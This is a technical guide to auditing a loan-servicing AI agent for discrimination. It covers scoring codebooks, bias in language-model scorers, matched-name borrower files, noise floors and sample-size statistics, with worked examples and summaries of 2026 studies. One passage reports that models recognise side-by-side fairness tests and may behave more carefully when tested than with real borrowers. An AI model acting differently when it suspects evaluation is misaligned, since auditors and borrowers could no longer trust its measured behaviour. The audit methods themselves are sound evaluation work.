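A warning about repossession may be accurate and useful, or it may frighten a borrower into paying with money they need for rent. Module 9 covers whether a servicer tells borrowers that foreclosure will happen sooner than the servicer actually intends. The scorer can apply the same test to a car loan by recording what the reply threatens, by when, and whether the servicer's policy allows that step on that date.

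Reading level is also hard to classify. Standard formulas estimate it from the length of sentences and words, so software can calculate it for every reply. A reply that is harder to read, or that doesn't mention the deferral until the fourth paragraph, changes what borrowers get only if it stops some of them from accepting an offer. An auditor can score these features separately and check in the production logs whether borrowers who received such replies accepted plans less often, although those borrowers may have differed in other ways.

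The language of the reply usually matters more than its style. Regulation X allows servicers to send the disclosures it requires in another language if they provide English versions on request, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. CFPB examiners also ask whether staff who speak other languages have the same training and authority as their colleagues. For an agent, the equivalent check is whether the Spanish version has the same policy library as the English one and can also post a deferral, rather than only take a message.

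### The codebook and the human scorers

A codebook is a set of written instructions that defines each item, lists its allowed values and explains how to handle doubtful cases. The entry for "deferral disclosed" might read: "Score yes if the reply names the deferral and explains how to get it. Score no if it mentions only 'options' or 'assistance'." Two people who apply the entry independently should usually reach the same answer.

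Scorers should judge one reply at a time without knowing the borrower's group. Software can replace names and addresses with the same neutral placeholder. To judge accuracy, scorers also need account facts, such as the days late and the amount owed, but they can get these from a short fact sheet instead of the borrower's letter, whose writing style could reveal the group. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on earlier evidence that models that mark essays pick up demographic cues in writing style even without labels, and people may do this too. A reply in Spanish will still reveal something about the borrower, but bilingual scorers should read it in the original because translating it could change its tone.

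After this blind scoring, the auditor can compare pairs of replies side by side, using the rating scheme from *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025). Human raters judge how much the replies to different groups differ, and then separately whether the question justified the difference.

At least two people should score the same sample independently. A few hundred replies may be enough for common items, but rare ones such as false threats need a larger or targeted sample. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of replies on which the scorers gave the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects this for the agreement they would reach by chance:

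kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people score 200 replies for whether they disclose the deferral. Both answer yes for 150 and no for 30. They disagree on the other 20, with each answering yes for 10, so they agree on 90% overall. Each answered yes 80% of the time, so chance alone would give 68% agreement (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, which most researchers would accept. Now suppose they score the same replies for false threats. Both find a threat in 2 replies and no threat in 188. They disagree on the other 10, with each finding a threat in 5. Agreement rises to 95%, but kappa falls to 0.26, because they rarely agree on which replies contain a threat.

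An average across items would hide weak agreement on a single item. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), people and model scorers agreed fairly well on two items, with kappas of 0.60 to 0.85 on a version that gives credit for near misses. On a third item, whether a reply stayed in character, kappa was only 0.13 to 0.19.

Scorers may disagree about courtesy even when they score carefully. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) points out that groups of raters disagree systematically on subjective questions, so a score that matches the average rater may not match any actual group. Borrowers of different ages or backgrounds might reasonably disagree about whether a first-name greeting is friendly or rude. The auditor could recruit scorers from several groups and report each group's courtesy scores separately. This is unnecessary for scoring whether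 a reply states the right balance.

### Two replies to the car-loan borrower

Suppose two borrowers share the account and the letter of the car-loan case, and the agent sends them these replies.

> **Reply A.** Thank you for telling us about your hours. You qualify for a deferral, which moves your two missed payments to the end of the loan. This adds about $260 in interest, and you can reduce it by paying the $250 now. Your next payment of $430 is still due on its usual date. To accept, reply YES within 10 days.

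> **Reply B.** Thank you so much for reaching out to us. We are truly sorry to hear that the warehouse cut your hours, and we understand how stressful this must be. Your account is 45 days past due, and your vehicle may be subject to repossession if the balance remains unpaid. We can review possible options once you send a letter from your employer confirming your return date. In the meantime, please pay $860 by Friday.

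| Item | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the request as complete | Yes | No, asks for an employer's letter |
| Names the deferral | Yes | No, only "possible options" |
| Plan offered | Two payments deferred | None |
| Due within 30 days | $430 | $1,290 |
| States the cost of the plan | Yes, about $260 | No |
| Responds to the offer of $250 | Yes | No |
| Deadline | 10 days, to accept | Friday, to pay |
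| Mentions repossession | No | Yes |
| Average sentence length | 12 words | 15 words |
| Courtesy, from 1 to 5 | 3 | 5 |

Reply B is warmer but leaves the borrower much worse off. A scorer who gave each reply a single mark for helpfulness might rate them about the same. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) found a similar pattern in chatbots that gave emotional support as a friend or a therapist would. The chatbots differed substantially in how often they endorsed or reframed what users told them, but lay raters gave them nearly equal marks for helpfulness, 2.87 and 2.78.

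The table does not show whether race contributed to the difference. The agent might have written Reply B because of the borrower's name, or it might give either answer at random to the same file. Matched tests of the agent can distinguish between these explanations.

### How an automated scorer adds its own bias

A large servicer's agent may send more replies in a day than people could score in a month, so an auditor will probably want a language model to do most of the scoring. Ordinary software can read fees, dates, waiting times and amounts from the records. The model is useful for questions such as whether a reply explained the deferral clearly, but it may favour some borrowers for the same reasons the agent does. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines scoring bias as systematically different scores for texts that differ only in surface features irrelevant to their meaning. In an example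 from *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), ChatGPT gave the same third-grade essay a higher score when the prompt described the student as "White" than when it used "Black". A single essay shows that the problem can happen, but not how often.

Much better evidence comes from contact centres, which use language models to grade their employees' calls. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models on 3,000 real call transcripts. The three researchers worked at Observe.AI, a contact-centre software company. The models answered yes-or-no questions from a set of 30, such as whether the employee had greeted the customer. The researchers then changed one detail about the employee or the call and asked again. Another model checked that each edited transcript kept its meaning, and people reviewed the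 results.

The answer changed in 5.4% to 13.0% of pairs, depending on the model. Averaged across models, changing the employee's name to suggest a different ethnicity changed 6.0% of answers. Adding a few words associated with the group, such as a brief "Gracias", raised the figure to 9.7%. For religion, the figures were 6.3% with names alone and 9.2% with added phrases. Notes from earlier coaching had the largest effect, at 16.4%. If this carries over to loan servicing, hiding names will remove only part of the problem, and a scorer should never see staff notes that call a borrower "evasive".

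Some of these changes were random. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also ran unchanged transcripts repeatedly to measure how much each model's output varies without any edits, which is called the noise floor. Claude 4 Sonnet had a noise floor of 1.3%, well below its 5.4% rate on edited transcripts. For DeepSeek R1 the figures were 9.0% and 10.9%, so most of its apparent bias could be noise. The researchers treat the excess over the noise floor as systematic for every model, which seems too confident for DeepSeek R1.

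The study also does not show whether the models marked any group down overall, which an auditor needs to know. Its flip rate counts changes in both directions, so a model could have a high rate even if it marked no group down overall. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the scores concerned employees, not customers. Two findings should still be useful to auditors. GPT-4o and a version of GPT-5 mini were about equally accurate, at 83% and 81%, but their flip rates were 8.5% and 6.3%, so high accuracy does not establish that a scorer is fair. Telling eight of the models to be fair had effects ranging from a 4.2-point fall in the flip rate to a 0.3-point rise.

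Asking the scorer for its reasons does not solve the problem either. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two texts after reading a label about each author. Labels for race and gender made little difference. But swapping "educated" and "uneducated" moved one model's choices by 74 percentage points on creative writing, and every model favoured older authors to some extent. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the author's age. If a reply reveals a borrower's age or schooling, that information could influence a servicing scorer in the same way without appearing in its written reasons.

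The scoring prompt can also introduce bias. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), the prompt sensibly tells the scorer to judge outcomes and ignore tone. But it also tells the scorer which of the two candidates belongs to a disadvantaged group and that any difference in outcome reflects demographics alone. The paper acknowledges that this could prime the scorer, and reports that the order of the candidates mattered too. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) uses a design better suited to a servicing audit. Its scorer rated 2,880 replies to spoken questions for helpfulness, assumed competence, formality and condescension, without being told the speaker's accent or gender.

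### Testing the scorer with a changed name

An auditor can measure how a scorer reacts to names by giving it copies of replies that differ only in the borrower's name. The auditor takes 200 stored replies and makes two copies of each, one addressed to a borrower with a distinctively white name and one to a borrower with a distinctively Black name. The scorer marks all 400 copies in random order, using the same codebook as in the audit. It then marks one set again, unchanged, so the auditor can measure how much its marks vary on identical text.

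Suppose the item is "explains the deferral clearly" and the scorer rates the two copies differently for 14 of 200 replies. It marks down the copy with the Black name in 11 of these and the copy with the white name in 3, a net difference of 8 replies, or 4 percentage points. If the main audit later finds a 5-point gap on this item, the scorer could account for most of it. But a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the auditor should repeat the test with more replies before attributing the gap to the scorer.

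Hiding names in the main audit should remove this effect, but the test is still worth running because masking software misses some names, especially unusual ones. The auditor can repeat it with other cues that masking leaves in place, such as a Spanish greeting or a phrase the agent has quoted from the borrower's letter. Using a scorer from a different developer than the agent's also makes sense, since two versions of the same model may share blind spots.

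Human scores can be used to correct the scoring model's remaining errors. According to *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), a model's errors differ from one trait to another, and a small set of essays marked by people can be used to estimate and correct them. In a discrimination audit, the correction must also allow for errors that differ between groups. Suppose 80% of replies in both English and Spanish disclose the deferral, but the scorer misses 5% of the disclosures in English and 12% of those in Spanish. The measured rates will be 76% and about 70%, a gap of almost 6 points where none exists. Adding the same correction to both rates would leave the gap in place, so people need to score enough replies in each language to estimate its errors separately.

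### What the logs need to contain

None of this works if the servicer stores only the final message. The CFPB's examination procedures direct examiners to Regulation X's requirements on retaining records and maintaining a servicing file for each mortgage, but those rules predate language model agents. An auditor needs the following for every request:

- the borrower's message and the account record as they stood when the agent read them, including staff notes
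- each policy document the agent retrieved
- the exact model version, the version of the servicer's instructions, and settings that affect randomness
- every software action the agent attempted, with its inputs, result and time
- the agent's draft, any edits by staff, and the message that finally went out, with its language
- the plan offered, the plan posted, any fees, and the reason for a refusal or referral
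- what happened after a referral, including who decided and when
- the codebook version, the scoring model and its prompt, and each score

Version numbers matter because a servicer may change its agent several times a year. Suppose it installs a new model on June 1 that grants more deferrals, and one group sends most of its requests in the spring. There would be a gap between groups in the annual figures even if each model treated everyone alike. If each record includes the version, the auditor can compare borrowers who dealt with the same model. A general product name is not enough, since the developer may update the model behind it.

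Settings do not always make a model repeatable. *The Voice Behind the Words* set its scorer's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, but *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* could not do this because Claude Opus 4.8 does not accept a temperature setting. An auditor who reruns a stored request may therefore get a different reply from the one the borrower received. The log has to include the original reply, because a later run cannot show for certain what the agent sent.

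## Testing the agent with matched borrower files

A matched test gives the agent borrower files that are identical except for one cue, such as the name, and compares how it handles each. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes an earlier use of this method, a 2004 experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Callback rates differed substantially depending on whether the name suggested a white or a Black applicant.

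Bertrand and Mullainathan could not send one employer the same résumé repeatedly, because the employer would have noticed. An agent normally has no memory of earlier files, so an auditor can submit the car-loan request as Emily Walsh, then as Lakisha Washington, then as Emily Walsh again. The agent may answer Emily Walsh differently the second time. Different answers for the two names mean little until the auditor knows how often the answer changes when the name stays the same.

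### Building and running the files

The auditor begins with a set of base files, each containing everything the agent would read about a real borrower, including payment history, loan terms, staff notes and the borrower's message. Requests in the production logs are good models, since invented letters tend to be too tidy. Most of the files should be borderline. An agent that follows its policy will refuse a deferral to anyone 75 days late, whatever the name, and will probably grant one to a borrower who encloses a pay slip and a letter from the employer. The car-loan message gives a return date but no proof, so the borrower's name is more likely to affect the decision.

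Every name should appear on every base file. Otherwise, differences between the files can look like discrimination. In one part of *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found that job applications with Black names averaged 3.01 on a five-point scale and those with white names averaged 3.43, because their schedule had put the Black names on weaker applications. When they distributed the names evenly, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for white names.

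The files should go through the system the servicer runs, with its own instructions, policy library and software tools, because testing the underlying model alone may give a different result. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave the same medical cases to 24 configurations of 17 models. The share of responses that gave the reference patient a high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%.

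To run the tools safely, the auditor needs a copy of the account software and must reset it after every run. If the first run posts a deferral and nobody removes it, the borrower's file in the second run will already show a deferral in the past year. The agent will refuse to grant another, and the auditor may wrongly attribute the refusal to the borrower's name.

Each file should arrive on its own, as a real request would, because a model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it does with borrowers. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models applications both singly and in sets of several versions side by side. When they later asked the models in an open question what the request was for, the models described 89% of the sets, and none of the single applications, as tests of fairness or bias.

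The auditor then runs each file several times, with the names in random order. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, recommend sending all requests within a short period, so that the auditor doesn't mistake the effect of a model update for an effect of the name. A later update can also make the results out of date, a problem that *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examines for externally hosted models. Finally, the auditor scores the outcomes with the codebook and compares them pair by pair.

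### What each cue signals

Names are the usual cue for race, and language models are good at inferring race from them. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, had models infer the race of voters in Florida and North Carolina from their names. The best result was 84.7% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

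But a name also suggests social class. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, asked ten volunteers to rate the 30 names in their test. The volunteers identified the intended race every time. They also rated the Black names as lower in social status 56% of the time, but never the white names. They assumed that people with the Hispanic names were born abroad in 95% of ratings. If an agent offers Lakisha Washington less than Emily Walsh, it may be reacting to race, to perceived social class, or to both. The auditor can report that the agent treats borrowers with the Black names worse, but not that race alone is the reason.

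An auditor can investigate further by adding white names that people associate with lower status. If the agent treats these names like the Black names, class becomes the more likely explanation. Published ratings are not much help in choosing these names, so the auditor may have to collect new ratings. According to *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a widely used 2017 study of audit names measured only perceived race, and a 2022 study of perceived class gave its results for individual names in a chart, without a table of figures.

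Each group needs many names, because with only one or two the auditor cannot separate a reaction to the group from a reaction to a particular name. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) used 40 per group, chosen from data on more than 136,000 first names. The names should also be distinctive, since a weak signal pulls the measured gap towards zero (*Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, 2026). An easy check, described in *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), is to ask the model under test to classify the names. However, many Black borrowers have names that suggest little about race, and a test limited to distinctive names does not show how the agent treats them.

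A borrower's address can suggest their race, but it also indicates income and determines which state's law applies. States differ in what a lender must do before repossessing a car, so an agent might rightly send different letters to borrowers in two states. The auditor can control for both income and state law by pairing neighbourhoods in the same city that have similar incomes but different racial make-up.

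A letter in Spanish suggests the borrower's national origin and also changes the agent's task. The agent might overlook the borrower's return date because it reads Spanish less well, or it might understand the letter and still offer less. Either way the borrower is worse off, but the remedies differ. To tell the two causes apart, the auditor can add a version in which the letter is in English and only the preferred-language field is set to Spanish. A bilingual writer should prepare the Spanish letters, since a clumsy translation would itself put the borrower at a disadvantage.

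Dialect is harder to match because small changes in grammar can alter the meaning. In African American English, "they be cutting my hours" describes something that happens regularly. An agent that interpreted this correctly could reasonably treat the hardship as possibly long-term. Speakers of the dialect should therefore write the letters and confirm that both versions state the same facts. Dialect may also suggest less schooling, so the auditor should include a control letter that is just as informal but has no association with race.

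Names are weak evidence of age, and Morla and colleagues left age out of their test because they would have had to state it explicitly. A servicer usually has the borrower's date of birth on file, so the auditor can change the birth year from 1988 to 1953. The rest of the file must be plausible for both ages. An agent might doubt that a 73-year-old will return to full shifts in a warehouse, but a letter about an unexpected repair bill would suit either age.

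Results for one cue may not carry over to another. Young and Matthews cite research covering 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on models' answers. They also suggest that models may answer more guardedly when race is stated than when it is hinted at. The auditor should report results for each cue separately, since an agent that ignores names may still react to dialect.

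### Conversations with a simulated borrower

A single message is easy to match, but the agent may reply with a question that someone has to answer. If an employee plays the borrower, the answers will vary from run to run. A language model could play the part more cheaply, but if it is given the borrower's name, it may write differently as Lakisha Washington than as Emily Walsh. The auditor would then be measuring the bias of two models at once.

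The simulated borrower therefore needs fixed facts and fixed wording. The auditor lists the questions the agent is likely to ask and writes one answer to each. If the agent asks for proof, the borrower offers a pay slip. If it asks for a letter from the employer, the borrower replies that this will take eight days. If it asks for more money, the borrower repeats that $250 is the limit. A small model can match the agent's question to the prepared answer, as long as its input never includes the borrower's name.

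Conversations can still diverge if the agent asks different questions. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated clinical agent that ordered tests and then read the results. They kept the result of a given test from depending on the patient's group. An agent that ordered different tests still received different information, and they treat this as one way that bias can spread through a task, not as an error to remove. Likewise, if the servicing agent asks only Lakisha Washington for an employer's letter, the auditor should count the extra request as an outcome and let the conversation run to its end.

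The simulated borrower should not have unlimited patience. Real borrowers stop replying, and a borrower who answers every question immediately will probably get the deferral eventually under any name. The eight-day delay makes the test more realistic. If the agent asks for two letters, one after the other, the account will go from 45 to 61 days late, past the limit for a deferral.

### The noise floor in AgentFairBench

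AgentFairBench, which Morla and colleagues released in June 2026, illustrates both why auditors need to measure an agent's noise floor (its variation on unchanged files) and how they can misuse it.

The benchmark contains 48 invented cases: 24 job applications, 12 loan applications and 12 emergency patients. Each case appears under six names, one for a man and one for a woman from each of three groups (white, Black and Hispanic). The model returns a decision and a score. For loans, the decision is whether to approve the application, and the score is an interest-rate tier from 1 to 5. The researchers also used five versions of the instructions, including one that told the model to reason step by step and another that told it to imagine a panel discussing the case. They ran most requests two or three times and collected 7,909 decisions in all from three Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable)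 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Haiku returned a different score on about two-thirds of repeated requests.

Morla and colleagues measured disparity as the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores on each case, averaged across cases. In an early draft, they divided this by the average difference between two runs of an unchanged request and got a ratio of about 2.4. Nearly all of that ratio came from comparing a range of six scores with a range of two, because the range of six is larger on average even when scores vary only by chance. They had interpreted it as substantial disparity.

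The mathematics is short. Suppose that names have no effect, so all scores on a case vary around the same average, following a normal curve with standard deviation σ. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of √2 σ, and its average size is:

√2 σ × √(2/π) = 2σ/√π ≈ 1.13σ

With six scores, a point x lies between the lowest and the highest unless all six fall below x or all six fall above it. If F(x) is the probability that one score falls below x, then the probability that x lies inside the range is 1 − F(x)⁶ − (1 − F(x))⁶. Adding this up over every value of x gives the expected width of the range:

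∫ [1 − F(x)⁶ − (1 − F(x))⁶] dx ≈ 2.53σ

Dividing 2.534 by 1.128 gives a ratio of about 2.25, even though the names made no difference. Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If an agent grants a deferral on a file 90% of the time, two runs will disagree 18% of the time, but six runs will include at least one disagreement 47% of the time. Auditors can avoid this by comparing the six names with six runs under a single name, or by comparing names only two at a time.

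Morla and colleagues tested whether the same group keeps coming last, which the width of the range does not show. They shuffled the six group labels at random within each case, 10,000 times, and counted how often the shuffled groups' averages were as far apart as the real ones.

The two methods gave different results. With the corrected comparison, the median ratio was 0.88 across the 23 combinations of model, subject and instructions that had a usable noise floor, so the names usually spread the scores no further than chance would. Two combinations, both with Llama, had ratios clearly above 1, but no group consistently did worse in either. In the shuffling test, 4 of 34 combinations showed a consistent order, all of them in hiring and none in loans. In each of the four, the names of white men scored lowest, between 1.4 and 2.7 points below the top group on a 100-point scale. In another hiring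 combination, which narrowly missed significance, the names of Black men scored lowest.

This is weak evidence about servicing. The cases are loan applications, not requests from borrowers in arrears. Each decision comes from a single call to the model, and no software tool runs. One version of the instructions lets the model respond with a request for more information, but it never receives any. Haiku approved 94% of the cases that the researchers meant to be borderline, which left little room for a name to change the decision. Llama approved 56% of them and still showed no consistent order, which is better evidence against a large effect. The researchers recommend 36 cases with three runs each, or about 50 with two, to detect a moderate effect (half the standard deviation of the noise).

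### Why the share of changed decisions can mislead

For a yes-or-no outcome such as "deferral offered", auditors often report the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the decision changes. Part of that rate is noise, because an agent can give different decisions on the same file. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran their clinical agent ten times on each of 16 unchanged cases, and 8.7% of the comparisons between runs gave different decisions. The figure was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug, for which the agent had no written criteria. A servicing agent may be just as inconsistent in judging "temporary hardship" if the policy does not define it, so the auditor needs a separate noise floor, the flip rate between identical runs, for each outcome.

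A flip rate close to the noise floor does not show that the agent is fair. Suppose it grants a deferral with probability p under one name and q under the other. The chance that a pair of runs will disagree is:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The first term on the right is the average of the noise floors under the two names. The effect of the name adds only the square of the difference between the two grant rates. If the agent grants the deferral to Emily Walsh 80% of the time and to Lakisha Washington 70% of the time, the noise floors are 32% and 42%, which average 37%. The flip rate is 38%, so the ten-point difference in grant rates raises it by only one point.

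The direction of the changes is much more informative. In this example, only Emily Walsh gets the deferral in 24% of pairs and only Lakisha Washington gets it in 14%, so Walsh's overall deferral rate is ten points higher. McNemar's test ignores the pairs with matching decisions and gives the probability of a split at least this uneven among the rest if both directions were equally likely.

Setting the temperature to zero, which turns off the model's randomness, does not reliably make its answers consistent. It removed all disagreement between repeated answers from three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but the answers of a model hosted by another company still differed in 2.3% of comparisons. The setting can also exaggerate small effects. An agent that would grant a deferral 51% of the time under one name and 49% under another might, at temperature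 zero, always grant it under the first and never under the second. If the servicer runs its agent with randomness on, the auditor should test it that way.

### How many pairs the test needs

The number of pairs depends on the share in which the decision differs (D) and the net gap between the two names (G):

pairs = (1.96√D + 0.84√(D − G²))² ÷ G²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size if it exists. If 5% of pairs differ and the net gap is 1 percentage point, then 3% of pairs favour one name and 2% the other. The formula gives about 3,900 pairs, of which roughly 118 would favour one name and 78 the other.

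Without matching, the auditor would need far more files. Distinguishing a deferral rate of 30% in one group from 29% in a separate group would take about 32,600 files in each group. This figure comes from 7.85 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.29 × 0.71) ÷ 0.01², where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84 before rounding. The two files in a matched pair have the same arrears, income and other facts that affect the decision. Separate borrowers differ in these facts, and that variation can easily hide a one-point gap.

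Matching helps less when the agent is noisy, because more pairs differ by chance. The last two rows of this table use the overall and the highest noise floors from Bellibatlu and colleagues' clinical agent.

| Share of pairs that differ | Pairs needed for a 1-point gap | Pairs needed for a 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,570 | 390 |
| 5% | 3,920 | 980 |
| 8.7% | 6,830 | 1,700 |
| 17.9% | 14,000 | 3,500 |

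The auditor can reduce the noise by running each file several times under each name and comparing how often the runs end in a deferral. Taking the majority decision of five runs also reduces the noise, by 39% in Bellibatlu and colleagues' study, but it tests a different agent from the one borrowers deal with, which decides after a single run.

The pairs also need to come from many different base files. Ten letters with 390 pairs of names each would produce 3,900 pairs, but the result might hold only for those ten letters. Around 260 letters with 15 pairs of names each would produce the same number and be much safer. Bellibatlu and colleagues estimated a noise floor of 13.6% from four cases and 8.7% from 16.

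Cost should not be a serious obstacle. Morla and colleagues put the price of 1,080 requests to Haiku at about $2.20. At that rate, 7,800 would cost about $16. Testing a servicing agent would cost many times more because it makes several longer calls for each request, but probably still less than the staff time needed to write the files.

### Positive controls and multiple comparisons

A test that finds no gap may be unable to detect one. To rule this out, the auditor can run a positive control by planting a known gap and checking that the test recovers it. Morla and colleagues did this with a mock model that took 25 points off the score whenever the name was that of a Black woman. Vohra and Ravikiran planted smaller gaps in their rankings. Their analysis recovered a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For planted gaps of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish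 from zero, so the test could easily have missed real gaps of that size.

These controls mainly check the statistics. A servicer can check the whole process by giving a test copy of its agent a biased instruction, such as to demand an employer's letter from any borrower whose surname is on a certain list. If the scorers and the analysis do not detect this bias, finding no discrimination in the real agent is only weak evidence that there is none.

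The opposite risk is finding gaps that do not exist. This risk grows with the number of comparisons, and 5 cues and 10 outcomes make 50. A common remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those the auditor reports. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit equal to 5% times its rank divided by the number of comparisons. The auditor then finds the largest p-value within its limit and reports that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

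For example, ten comparisons might give p-values of 0.002, 0.008, 0.021 and 0.040, with the other six above 0.10. Four are below 0.05, but the limits for the four smallest p-values are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so only the first two remain significant.

The outcome also depends on which comparisons the auditor includes. Morla and colleagues changed their original rule because it counted some overlapping data twice, and they disclosed the change. Four combinations survived under the new rule, compared with the six that would have survived under the original.

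### Showing that a gap is small

A servicer will usually want to claim more than "no significant difference", since a test with only 50 pairs would probably give the same result. An equivalence test can support the stronger claim that any gap is small. The auditor sets a margin, such as 1 percentage point, then checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −1 and +1. Huang and Hooker propose a version of this rule for insurance prices. The system passes if the interval is entirely inside the margin, fails if it is entirely outside, and receives a verdict of "insufficient information" if the interval crosses the margin.

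Suppose an auditor runs 4,300 pairs and the decision differs in 215. If 112 of these favour Emily Walsh and 103 favour Lakisha Washington, the gap is 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 0.8, and the agent passes. If the split is 125 to 90, the gap is 0.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.4. This gap would be significant under McNemar's test, but the equivalence verdict is "insufficient information" because the true gap could be on either side of the margin.

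The auditor should justify the choice of margin before the test. At a servicer that receives 50,000 requests a year from borrowers with distinctively Black names, a one-percentage-point gap means 500 fewer deferrals a year. ECOA sets no tolerance for disparate treatment, so passing the test would not excuse a small gap that it had clearly detected.

Equivalence tests can need even more pairs than tests for a difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) calculates the number of matched pairs needed as (1.645 + 0.842)² × D ÷ margin², where D is the share of pairs that differ. If D is 5% and the margin is one point, the test needs about 3,090 pairs. The formula is meant to give 80% power when the true gap is zero, but it gives about 60%, because the interval can cross the margin at either end and the formula allows a 20% risk at each. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 lowers the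 risk at each end to 10% and raises the requirement to about 4,280 pairs. If the true gap is half a point, the auditor will need about 12,400 pairs to show that it is less than one point.

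## What tests of language models have found

No published matched test appears to cover an agent that answers borrowers in arrears. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which language models chose remedies for consumer complaints, recommended mortgage decisions or judged requests for financial help. Several found that models treated Black people or less educated writers worse, while others found no gap or a small one in the opposite direction.

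### Consumer complaints in 36 writing styles

People who write to a servicer differ in vocabulary, grammar and politeness, and these differences are partly related to age, schooling and income. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested whether they affect what a complainant receives. It used complaints from the CFPB's public database, where consumers describe disputes with financial companies in their own words. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, with instructions to keep every fact. The styles covered every combination of two ages, two levels of education, three levels of socioeconomic status, and an urban, suburban or rural home.

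Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary correction and a payment. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini are language models that return a single answer, while Jev returns a probability for each option. Priest registered the main hypotheses in advance and tested them once, on 1,000 complaints not used earlier in the study.

The models gave slightly more generous remedies when the writing style suggested an older, college-educated or better-off writer. No gap in the rate of payments exceeded 0.5 percentage points. The largest was GPT-4o-mini's gap between college and high-school styles, at 0.47 points (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.83). There was no detectable difference between urban and rural styles.

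GPT-4o-mini recommended a payment for only 8.6% of the texts, so the half-point gap means that the high-school styles received about 5% fewer payments than the college styles. If an agent that grants 70% of deferral requests had the same relative shortfall, the gap would be nearly four points. The actual gap might well be smaller, but it could exceed half a point.

Priest also found that vocabulary, grammar, formality and politeness accounted for a little over 40% of GPT-4o-mini's education gap, and the complaint's organisation for about 30%. The content accounted for very little. The car-loan borrower, who put the whole request into one long sentence, could therefore be at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to the hardship.

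### Why group gaps and unstable decisions are separate findings

Individual decisions changed much more often than one would expect from the gaps between groups. When Priest compared two styles of the same complaint, GPT-4o-mini made different payment decisions in 3.8% of pairs and GPT-5-mini in 6.3%. For Jev, the figure was between 2.6% and 3.3%. In 23% of complaints, GPT-5-mini did not make the same payment decision for all 36 versions.

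Most of these changes cancel out in a group average. Suppose 3.8% of pairs differ when one version has a college style and the other a high-school style. A net gap of 0.47 percentage points would mean the college version does better in about 2.1% of pairs and the high-school version in about 1.7%.

Most of the instability had little to do with the group a writing style suggested. For Jev's payment probabilities, style effects that appeared with both rewriting models accounted for 1.6% of the variation among versions of a complaint. The choice of rewriting model accounted for 47%. Another 39% came mostly from the wording of the individual rewrite, and 12% came from the order of the options and differences between repeated runs.

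Losing a deferral because of an unlucky phrase harms the car-loan borrower as much as losing it because of a surname, but only the surname points to discrimination. An agent can also discriminate consistently. If it always asked borrowers with Black names for an employer's letter and never asked anyone else, repeated runs of the same case would all give the same result.

The gaps were small even though the systems responded to the text. Priest had a model edit 200 complaints, either adding a documented bank error that cost the customer money or recasting the problem as the customer's own mistake. The difference between these versions was 49 times the largest style gap for GPT-4o-mini, 75 times for Jev and 387 times for GPT-5-mini. But the edits were drastic, and the ratios would probably be lower for the smaller differences between borderline deferral requests.

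Some rewrites also changed the facts by mistake. Two other language models checked a sample. One flagged changes that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of rewrites and the other in 11.7%, though they seldom agreed on which ones. These mistakes do not explain most of the instability, because GPT-4o-mini's decisions still differed 94% as often after Priest removed every flagged rewrite.

### Rewriting every complaint in one style

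If style causes the gaps, a system could remove them by rewriting every complaint in one plain, polite style before deciding. Priest tried this on 500 complaints. On the three-step scale of remedies, GPT-4o-mini's education gap fell by 94% and its socioeconomic gap by 87%. The gaps in payments, which matter more to the complainant, fell less, from 0.63 to 0.14 points for education and from 0.80 to 0.42 for socioeconomic status. GPT-4o-mini still responded to changed facts almost as strongly as before.

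Jev had slightly favoured older and college-educated styles, but after the same rewriting it favoured younger and high-school styles by nearly as much. A servicer that tested this remedy on one model and later switched to another could therefore create a new gap while believing it had removed the old one.

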